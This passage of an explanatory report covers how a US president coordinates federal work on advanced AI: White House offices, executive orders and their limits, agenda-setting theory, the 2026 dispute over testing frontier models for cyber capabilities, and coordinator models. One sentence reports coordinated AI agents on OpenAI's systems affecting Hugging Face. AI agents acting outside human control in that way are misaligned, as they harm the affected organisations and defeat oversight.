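# How a US president can coordinate government work on advanced AI

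## Who does what in the executive branch, and what a president can order

The president heads the executive branch, the part of the United States government that carries out federal law. Fifteen departments do most of the branch's work, alongside separate agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress sets these bodies up by statute, gives them their powers and funds them. A much smaller group of staff offices, the Executive Office of the President, advises the president and coordinates the departments.

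Presidential coordination means getting several departments to act on one problem at the same time and towards the same end. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems now in use or in development, and their expected successors. It needs a lot of coordination because no department is dedicated to AI and many have a claim to part of it.

### Why no single department can handle advanced AI

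The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, whose supercomputers and scientific data are the basis of the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for research (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces. Homeland Security helps the owners of power grids, pipelines and hospitals defend them against cyberattacks. The Treasury enforces sanctions and monitors the financial system, and the intelligence agencies have information about foreign AI programmes that they can share with few outsiders.

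Data centres are a problem that crosses these lines. Companies train and run frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, in buildings that can each draw more than 100 megawatts of power. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to get such buildings up faster. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of the federal statute that defines AI, reproduces the order in full, and most of it is a list of who has to do what:

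- The Commerce Secretary judges whether a project's backers have committed at least $500 million, which is one way to qualify for help, and starts a scheme of financial support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives.
- The Interior and Energy Secretaries pick sites on federal land, and the Defense Secretary can lease land on military bases.
- The Environmental Protection Agency changes rules under the clean air and clean water laws and looks for contaminated sites fit for reuse.
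- The Army, which issues permits for building in rivers and wetlands, reviews whether data centres need a nationwide permit of their own.
- The Interior and Commerce Departments handle consultations on endangered species.
- The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, works with agencies on sparing projects a full environmental review.

Those powers come from more than half a dozen statutes, most of which give them to a particular official rather than the president. An Energy Secretary who finds an ideal site cannot grant its water permit, and the Army cannot offer the loan. Only the president could get all these officials to use their powers on the same problem at once. Even so, the order makes no one accountable for whether a given data centre gets built.

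### The White House offices and what each controls

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. Congress created it in 1976 to be "a source of scientific and technological analysis and judgment for the President" (statute quoted in Blevins, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, 2023). Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the assistant to the president for science and technology, and recent AI orders often address him by that title. OSTP can call agencies together, but it does not run their programmes or set their budgets. It is also very small, and for the 2027 fiscal year the administration requested $7.965 million and 33 staff positions for it (House Science Committee, 2026). OSTP has long borrowed additional staff from other agencies and from outside the federal government (Congressional Research Service, *The White House Office of Science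 and Technology Policy*). The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel drawn mainly from outside government, also provides advice. Trump set up the current council by Executive Order 14177 (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, so an agency that wants more money for AI has to persuade OMB before it can ask Congress with the president's backing. OMB also reviews agencies' major regulations before they take effect and writes memoranda on how agencies manage themselves. Two memoranda from 2024 covered how agencies use and buy AI, and in January 2025 Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise them.

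Security decisions go through the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum and staff for matters that span defence, diplomacy and intelligence. The national security adviser runs the staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Directives and Executive Orders*, the NSC collects facts and views from the agencies, analyses them, works out the alternatives and presents the choice to the president, who announces the decision in a directive. Much of the NSC's work is secret, which suits intelligence on foreign laboratories but can exclude civilian experts from the discussions.

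Two other offices cover narrower subjects. The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity strategy and reviews whether agencies' budget proposals fit it. The National Economic Council, led by the assistant to the president for economic policy, coordinates the economic departments on issues such as jobs and electricity prices. Neither office can move money between departments.

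The chief of staff largely decides who sees the president, which papers reach the president, and which disputes between departments the president has to settle in person. The president's attention is scarce even for documents the president signs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, reports that presidents rarely take a direct part in drafting their own orders. A coordinator with the chief of staff's backing can get a stubborn department's objection settled in a day, when it may otherwise go unresolved for months.

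Different parts of government therefore control expertise, money and access. OSTP can warn that a model-testing programme is too small, but OMB decides whether to request more money for it in the president's budget, and Congress decides whether to provide that money.

### What a president can sign

An executive order is a published, numbered instruction from the president to the executive branch. No statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue one, but hardly anyone disputes that presidents have that power. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes first to OMB and then to the attorney general, whose lawyers check its form and legality. Richards describes the usual process around those steps. The idea may come from the president or from an agency that wants a government-wide policy but cannot bind other agencies itself. OMB sends the draft to the agencies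 concerned, commonly through three drafts and three rounds of comments. The staff secretary, who manages the president's paperwork, makes sure that the relevant White House offices support the order and attaches a note of any remaining disagreement.

Nothing enforces this procedure, and presidents have skipped it for important orders. The rounds of comment are slow, but they give the departments that will have to do the work a chance to learn what it is and object.

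A presidential memorandum works much like an executive order but is less formal. Richards finds no clear difference in substance between orders, memoranda and proclamations, and all of them need the same kind of legal basis. The practical difference is publication. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives*, proclamations, executive orders and other documents of "general applicability and legal effect" must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A memorandum to a few agencies often doesn't have to be published there.

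A national security memorandum is a presidential directive produced through the NSC's process. Different administrations use different names for these directives. Presidents have increasingly used them for economic and domestic policy too, so they suit a technology with both civilian and military uses. President Biden issued one on AI in October 2024. The president may keep all or part of a directive secret, which prevents outsiders and officials without a clearance from checking what the secret parts require.

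The budget request is the president's yearly proposal to Congress for what each agency should spend. It is the only one of the four instruments that deals directly with money. If an agency is ordered to build something new but the request includes no money for it, the agency will conclude that it is not a priority for the president.

### Where the power stops

A directive has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already has, either from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute. To decide this, courts apply a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Courts still enforce these limits. In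 1996, a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Clinton that barred government contracts with firms that permanently replaced striking workers.

For AI, the limits on presidential orders matter most when an order applies to private companies. A president can tell CAISI to test models that companies share voluntarily, but needs authority from a statute to make companies share them. Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

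A president also cannot use an order to draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Most of the recent AI orders include a standard closing clause that reflects this limit. The clause in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) preserves the authority that the law gives to departments and makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress can go further and forbid an agency to spend any money on carrying out an order.

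The next president can also undo an order with a signature. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the policy in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Congress changes orders much less often because a president who likes an order can veto a bill to repeal it. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

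A lawful order may still fail. Obama signed an order in his first week in office as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open in 2024.

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is a recent and rather odd example of what a president can and can't change by order. It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term has the old legal meaning, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have given it. Only Congress can change the wording of the statute, so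 Trump gave Kratsios until 28 November to draft a definition for it to consider, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Agencies quickly made the changes they could make on their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, announced that it was updating its communications. The White House website changed the menu entry "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though the same menu still links to AI.gov. The new usage can mislead because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, while a federal document may now use the term for software as simple as a spam filter.

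### The five jobs of coordination

With these offices and instruments, coordinating the government on any subject comes down to five jobs:

1. Choosing the priority: deciding which problem deserves the president's time ahead of others.
2. Assigning the lead: naming the person or agency who answers for the result.
3. Writing the directive: turning the decision into taskings, each of which gives a named official something to produce or do, often by a date.
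4. Supplying resources: finding the money, staff and equipment.
5. Following up: checking what agencies have done and settling whatever has blocked them.

Executive Order 14179 can be compared with this list. Trump stated the priority in one sentence, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave the lead jointly to three White House officials: the science adviser, a special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Their main task was to send him an action plan within 180 days. The order provided no new money. The plan was due in July 2025 and appeared that month, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) confirms.

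That is a good record, but a plan is one of the easier things to ask for, because White House staff can write most of it themselves. Permits, loans and model tests require departments to use their own powers and spend their own money, and shared leadership and a lack of money hinder that work much more.

### Main presidential actions on AI, 2019 to 2026

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on AI.gov, contains the government's list of AI orders. The list covers both Trump terms up to June 2026 but omits the Biden years. The chronology below includes both presidents.

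- 11 February 2019: Trump signs an order on American leadership in AI, which makes AI research a priority for agencies.
- 3 December 2020: Trump sets principles for agencies' own use of AI.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Trump revokes on 20 January 2025.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI.
- 14 January 2025: Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which Trump revokes six months later.
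- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and calls for an AI action plan.
- 23 April 2025: Trump signs an order on AI education for young people.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs three orders, on data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission under the Energy Secretary.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order for a national AI policy framework, directed against state AI laws.
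- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI.
- 5 June 2026: The White House announces a presidential directive on AI in national security.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14434, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agencies' documents.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI work, without stating its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports.

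## Deciding which AI problems need the president's attention

A president can follow only a few subjects closely, so coordination starts with choosing them. Crises and campaign promises determine some of the choices. Tom Kalil, who worked on technology policy for 16 years in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, said in an interview that when a crisis like Ebola breaks out, staff can't decide to work on something else that year (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*). Campaign promises also take up time, because reporters and voters will ask what became of them. Most AI problems involve neither a crisis nor a campaign promise, so they have to compete for the president's attention.

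### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon described that competition in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. Researchers still use his model heavily. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it. Kingdon rejected the tidy sequence in which officials notice a problem, the bureaucracy works out the options and a leader picks the best one. He thought that three things develop separately:

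- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as one the government should fix. An accident or crisis can draw attention suddenly, but the attention rarely lasts unless the event confirms a worry that people already had.
- In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups pass proposals around and revise them, often for years. Proposals survive if they look workable, affordable and acceptable to specialists and elected officials.
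- In the political stream, elections, lobbying, the public mood and changes of personnel determine whether the people in power want to act.

Major change happens when the three streams meet, during what Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that a solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention usually moves on before anyone can design one. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

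Kalil did this during the Ebola outbreak. He already knew of a programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, that aimed to copy survivors' antibodies to protect people from a new disease much faster than a conventional vaccine could. When the Obama administration prepared an emergency funding request, he got money for the programme included. He thought it might help with Ebola, but he was mainly thinking of the next epidemic.

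*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises a later model by Herweg and colleagues that splits the window in two. A problem is first paired with a proposal in an "agenda window". The proposal then needs enough political support to get through a separate "decision window", where many issues that passed the first window fail.

### The change of position in spring 2026

The Trump administration's turn towards oversight of frontier models is a good test of this framework, because the administration started from the opposite position. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. Then the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public.

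The problem stream changed within weeks. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of the biggest banks the same month. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had worried for years about an outage in the systems they use to pay each other. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mythos made that worry urgent, which is how Kingdon thought crises usually work.

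The policy stream was fairly well prepared. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, and in early May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Officials who wanted the government to see models before release could propose extending this existing work.

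The difficulty lay in the political stream, where Trump's advisers disagreed. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes three camps. David Sacks, the former AI adviser who by then co-chaired PCAST, wanted a light touch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tight restrictions on models like Mythos. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and favoured a voluntary scheme. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should go out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", meaning one approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Wiles and Sacks both played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Trump's supporters were split too, and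 more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to make testing mandatory.

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. Sacks called Trump on the morning of the ceremony, and the White House cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on their flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks told Trump the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. Wiles and Bessent, who were surprised by the reversal, later persuaded him to sign a scaled-back version, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. He signed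 it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409.

The two-window version of Kingdon's model fits these events well, since the agenda window opened in April and the decision window did not open until June. The model's assumption that the streams run separately fits less well. Anthropic built the AI model that created the problem and controlled who could use it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it with Wiles and Bessent on 17 April, and the company later commented on the draft order alongside OpenAI and Google. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can act in all three streams at once.

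The model also explains events much better than it predicts them. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that its users define its terms loosely, and nobody could have used it in March to forecast an order in June. It is more useful for finding out what is missing. In May 2026 that was political agreement, which more technical work on testing AI models would not have produced.

### Turning a concern into a request

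Kalil told Greenberg (2023), in *Becoming a policy entrepreneur*, that he often met people who said their subject was extremely important. When he agreed and asked what they wanted him to do, they answered, "You should make it a priority." Many had no reply when he asked what that would look like.

Kalil devised an exercise in which people imagine a magic laptop that makes any press release they write come true. The release needs a headline that states the goal, a few paragraphs of context, and a short description of what each organisation has agreed to do. Each organisation must plausibly be willing and able to do its part, so the release can't have a company act directly against its shareholders' interests. In the White House, he used a variant in which the president offers to phone anyone in the world, and the visitor has to say whom to call and what to ask for.

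Writing the release exposes gaps in the plan early, such as a necessary action with no organisation listed to take it. Kalil then asks why each participant would benefit, who could best persuade it, and what evidence there is that its action would have the intended effect. He acknowledges that a confident official may push a solution that doesn't work.

Another of Kalil's rules is to talk to "who owns the paper". Government decisions take the form of documents such as orders, budgets, regulations and calls for research proposals. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil advises working out which document someone would have to write or edit, and then asking "Who has that document on their screen?" He got lines into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter. He also warns against mistaking activity for progress. OSTP staff could spend months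 on workshops, drafts and clearances for a report on gaps in federal research, but the report would solve nothing unless someone had planned what would happen next.

Take the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that checks both the sequence and the customer can stop a dangerous order. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends making such checks a requirement for research institutions that receive federal money, as House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes. An imaginary release might have the headline "Federally funded laboratories will buy DNA only from suppliers that screen", with these commitments under it:

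| Organisation | What it agrees to do | Document that has to change | Who drafts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Define adequate screening | Its framework for screening DNA orders, which Trump told it in May 2025 to revise or replace | OSTP staff |
| National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation | Require grant holders to use suppliers that meet the definition | The standard terms of their grants | Each agency's grants policy office |
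| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Publish a way to check that screening software works | A technical standard | The institute's scientists |
| CAISI | Test whether frontier models help customers disguise dangerous orders | Its test plans for new models | CAISI's evaluation staff |
| Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large suppliers | Screen every order and verify every customer to the new standard | Their screening procedures | Their compliance staff |

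The suppliers already screen orders, so they have a reason to agree to a common rule that would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Universities might object to delays. A private buyer with no federal grant could still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Preventing that would probably take a statute, and the paper would then need to go to a congressional committee. The House Science Committee has twice passed a bill on technical standards for screening, but a standard alone would not oblige anyone to follow it.

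Very little of this needs the president's personal attention. The president only has to tell all the agencies that fund research to adopt the same condition at the same time, and OSTP could draft that instruction.

### A test for what belongs at the top

Kalil makes the same point more generally: cabinet members and the officials just below them take many decisions that never need to reach the president. A problem has a claim on the president's own time when it meets one or more of four conditions:

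1. Solving it takes powers that belong to several agencies.
2. The agencies' missions conflict, so they want different outcomes.
3. The problem will get worse faster than the agencies can negotiate.
4. Only the president holds the power to act.

The fourth criterion is enough by itself to justify the president's attention, while the others count for more in combination. Agencies with overlapping powers often reach agreements without help, and an agency head can handle an urgent problem that falls within one agency's powers. But when agencies disagree and delay is dangerous, someone has to overrule one of them.

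Testing frontier models for cyber capabilities meets all four. The process Trump eventually ordered involves the Treasury, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and White House officials, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Their missions conflicted, and officials fought over whether the testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the security agencies. Days after CAISI published its new testing agreements, its staff had to take down the web page, and a source told Axios that the staff got no explanation. Time was also short. Even Sacks, who opposed heavy oversight, expected Chinese and other models to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months.

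Trump was also the only person who could settle the disagreement. The White House had chosen National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lead the response to Mythos. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, and that the two disagreed over who was responsible for what. Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Wiles could broker a truce between them, but only Trump could give either man an order that the other had to accept.

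DNA screening is a borderline case. It requires several agencies to work together, and research funders have some reason to resist a rule that slows down their grant holders. But they don't fundamentally object to it, and a few more weeks of drafting would do little harm. It warrants a presidential signature, a capable OSTP official, and perhaps ten minutes of the president's time.

One tax measure in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) may well be good policy, but it doesn't need the president's attention. The plan directs the Treasury to clarify that many AI training courses qualify as educational assistance under the tax code, so that employers can reimburse workers for them tax-free. The Treasury can issue that guidance on its own authority, no other agency has an obvious reason to object, and a delay of a few months would not be dangerous.

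Even a problem that needs the president's attention can reach the president too soon. Kalil came to think that before officials ask the president to approve an idea, they should check whether the government has people who can carry it out. If it doesn't, they should recruit them or drop the idea.

### Planning ahead and reacting to events

The Action Plan and the Mythos response show two different ways for the White House to take up AI problems.

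The plan took the six months that Trump's January 2025 order allowed. In February the government published a request for information, an open invitation to comment, and received more than 10,000 comments. OSTP led the work, and Dean Ball, then an adviser there, was the main staff drafter. Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

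Planning gave officials time to address issues that no emergency would have raised. The plan covers scientific datasets, statistics on how AI affects jobs, and research into why models produce the outputs they do. It names a lead agency for many of its actions. It also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including new kinds of security vulnerability, nine months before Mythos made those risks front-page news.

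But the plan doesn't rank its actions. It gives the Treasury's tax guidance the same standing as the evaluation of frontier models, which is little help to an understaffed agency deciding what to do first. It assigns no lead for some actions, such as a review of past Federal Trade Commission investigations. The number of comments is weak evidence of how widely the drafters consulted, since it doesn't show which comments changed the text. The plan also didn't settle who should test models. CAISI formally had the lead, but officials were still fighting over that role in May 2026.

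The response to Mythos had the opposite strengths. It quickly drew in people with the power to act, including Wiles, who had not usually worked on AI policy. The interest lasted, and by September she, Bessent and other officials were meeting almost daily to discuss AI risks, according to Raw Story.

The drawback was a poor process. Cairncross's office went over the wording of the draft order with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. TechCentral.ie, citing Politico, reports that the draft never went through the usual review by the departments. They therefore had no regular chance to object or point out mistakes. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without a dependable way to settle disagreements, policy depended on whoever had spoken to Trump last. They also accept that his doubts had some basis. The draft allowed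 for government access up to 90 days before release, a real delay in a fast-moving industry, and CAISI might have struggled to keep up when companies had recently released six models in three months.

Sacks raised his objection too late. He was entitled to make his case, and a president to change his mind, but if the objection had come up in a review two weeks earlier, Bessent and Cairncross could have answered it or changed the text before anyone boarded a plane.

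The agenda also tends to narrow to whatever has just gone wrong. Mythos alarmed the banks, which in turn alarmed Treasury Secretary Bessent, and his department ended up leading a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, which have much of the government's cyber expertise, have only consulting roles. Fears about models acting outside human control grew in July, after hundreds of coordinated AI agents running on OpenAI's systems affected the AI company Hugging Face.

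The White House needs both approaches, because with planning, a proposal can be ready when an event makes the president want one. This worked for Kalil's DARPA programme. It partly worked in 2026, when CAISI had the tests and agreements but nobody had the standing to settle the dispute over who should run the tests.

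## Choosing who leads: a coordinator, a council, a lead agency or a task force

Once a president has chosen a priority, someone has to be responsible for the result. In spring 2026, nobody was clearly responsible for the testing of frontier models. Presidents usually put someone in charge in one of four ways.

A White House coordinator, often called a czar, is a single official who coordinates agencies' work on one subject. A council is a standing group of department heads, chaired from the White House. A lead agency is responsible for a result that other agencies contribute to. A task force is a temporary group set up to answer a question or finish a job, usually by a set date.

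| | Coordinator | Council | Lead agency | Task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI example | David Sacks, 2025–26 | White House AI Council, 2023–25 | Energy Department for the Genesis Mission; in a weaker form, OSTP's AI office from 2021 | Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026 |
| Access to the president | Often excellent, but personal | Through the chair | Through the department's head, who has much other business | Depends on who leads it |
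| Control of money | Usually none | None of its own, though members control their departments' budgets | Its own budget, but nobody else's | Usually none |
| Staff | A handful | The chair's staff, plus officials in each department | Its own workforce, including specialists | Mostly borrowed |
| Legal footing | The president's backing, sometimes an order | Usually an executive order | The statutes that give the department its powers | An order or an announcement |
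| Speed | Can start in days | Slow to set up, then steady | Quick if it already has the powers and people | Starts within weeks |
| When agencies disagree | Persuades them or appeals to the president | The chair seeks agreement, then refers the dispute upwards | Cannot overrule another department | The leaders negotiate, then refer the dispute upwards |

The last row is similar for all four because only the president can overrule a cabinet member. The arrangements differ in how often a dispute has to reach the president and how quickly it does.

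### Who led on AI before October 2026

Congress made the first choice in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. It required the director of OSTP to open a National AI Initiative Office and convene a committee of agencies. The director co-chairs the committee with an official from Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation, which take turns each year. The committee writes a strategic plan for federal AI research and proposes a coordinated research budget to OMB.

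The office has a lead agency's duties but not the means to carry them out. It has no research programmes of its own, and OMB can ignore the budget the committee proposes. This arrangement is good enough for slow work, such as keeping two agencies from funding the same research, but not for urgent decisions. The first strategic plan under the Act was due in January 2023 but didn't appear until May. By then ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, had taken over the main decisions.

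The clear advantage of a statute is that the next president can't revoke it. The Act's initiative runs for ten years. Congress has since used the same method for a Defense Department steering committee on the future of AI. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the yearly defence policy law, the committee must meet at least once every three months, whoever is defence secretary, and the deputy secretary must report by 31 January 2027.

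Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up the White House AI Council, with Reed as chair and more than two dozen senior officials as members, including most of the cabinet. The council's main job was to get agencies to carry out the order's more than one hundred tasks. It had no budget, but Reed worked directly under the chief of staff, so a department that missed a deadline would hear about it from someone close to the president. The Biden White House reported that agencies had completed the actions due in the first nine months on schedule, though this was its own assessment and many of the actions were reports and guidelines. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the council's legal basis.

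Trump relied on a coordinator instead. In December 2024 he chose the investor David Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks was a special government employee, a status for temporary experts that federal law limits to 130 days of work in a year. He had few staff and no budget, but Trump's trust gave him the power to get a good deal done. He helped lead the AI Action Plan, which came out on time. He opposed Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips, which the Commerce Department dropped in May 2025, and championed the December 2025 order against state AI laws. He could not get the same policy through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

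Sacks left the post in March 2026, yet his phone call to Trump that May still stopped the signing of an executive order. This suggests his influence had never really come from the post. That is a serious weakness in the arrangement, because a successor may have the title but very little influence. Nobody replaced Sacks for six months, so there was no coordinator when the Mythos model appeared a few weeks after he left.

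### What czars have achieved outside AI

Presidents have appointed czars for decades. *Czars in the White House* (2015), by the political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, examines cases including the energy czar of the 1970s, the drug czar of the late 1980s, the AIDS czar of the 1990s, George W. Bush's security czars after the September 11 attacks, and Obama's domestic policy czars. Vaughn and Villalobos argue that presidents use czars to manage a government that has become very complicated and to make progress when the parties are polarised. Their case studies allow a comparison between czars with different powers, though they can't establish how often czars succeed.

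Two energy czars who served in 1973 show how much a coordinator's powers matter. In June, President Nixon put John Love, the governor of Colorado, in charge of energy policy, with a small White House office and hardly any powers. Love resigned in December, complaining that it was hard even to get the president's attention. William Simon, who remained deputy Treasury secretary, replaced him in the middle of the Arab oil embargo. Congress had just passed a law that let the government allocate oil, and Nixon delegated that power to Simon, who soon had a large staff and could decide which regions and users got fuel. Simon's powers let him act faster than Love, but they didn't guarantee good policy, and economists have since blamed the allocation rules for some of the queues at petrol stations that winter.

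Kristine Gebbie, whom Clinton appointed as the first AIDS czar in 1993, had much the same trouble as Love. She left after about a year, amid complaints from activists that she had neither authority nor access. Congress tried to remedy this problem in drug policy with a 1988 law that lets the drug czar review what each department plans to spend on drug control and certify whether it is enough. The czar still can't set those budgets, but the review gives departments a reason to cooperate.

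#### The Year 2000 council

The best-known success is John Koskinen's work on the Year 2000 problem. Many computers stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, which threatened benefit payments, air traffic control and many other systems. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order in February 1998. Koskinen, who had recently retired as OMB's deputy director for management, became the council's chair with the rank of assistant to the president.

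Koskinen couldn't repair anyone's computers or dismiss anyone who failed to. He kept his own staff very small and left the repairs to the agencies. He did have several other things to work with:

- The order made each agency head responsible for that agency's systems, so no one could leave the matter to a technician.
- OMB collected progress figures every quarter and sorted agencies by how far behind they were. Koskinen and the OMB director reported jointly to Clinton.
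- Congress provided about $3.35 billion in emergency money in autumn 1998, and a House subcommittee published school-style grades for each department.
- Around 25 working groups dealt with private industries such as electricity and banking, over which the council had no authority at all. A 1998 law gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about their readiness.

About 35% of the government's most important systems were ready in February 1998, more than 90% by the end of March 1999, and 99.9% by December. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The worst known federal failure was a temporary loss of data from spy satellites. Some countries that had spent far less also had few problems, so part of the American work may have been unnecessary. If so, the government overestimated the danger, but its coordination still achieved what Clinton had asked for by a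 fixed deadline.

#### The Ebola coordinator

Obama appointed Ron Klain as Ebola response coordinator on 17 October 2014, after a patient died in Dallas and two of his nurses caught the disease. Klain was a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. Critics objected that he had no medical background, but the government already employed plenty of doctors. It lacked someone to get the health, defence, aid and border agencies to agree on who would do what.

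Klain reported to the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser, and had no authority over any department. Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion in November and got about $5.4 billion in December. By early December, the number of American hospitals ready to treat Ebola patients had risen from three to 35, and the number of laboratories able to test for the virus from 13 to 42. Many of these efforts had begun before Klain arrived, so not all the credit is his. The limits of his power became obvious in his first two weeks, when the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for returning health workers against the White House's wishes.

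Klain left in February 2015, when the danger to the United States had passed. He later argued for a permanent pandemic office in the White House so that the next president would not have to improvise one.

Koskinen and Klain both had a task that everyone understood, numbers to measure progress, new money from Congress and a president who visibly supported them. An AI coordinator would have much less of this. The work has no end date, and officials don't agree on what success would look like. A czar for all of AI would therefore start with a harder job than either man had, though one responsible for a single part of it, such as patching the software flaws that a new model has exposed, could start from a position much closer to Koskinen's.

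### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Its job is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to the post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Trump also wants it to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

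Four officials lead it, and all of them have other jobs:
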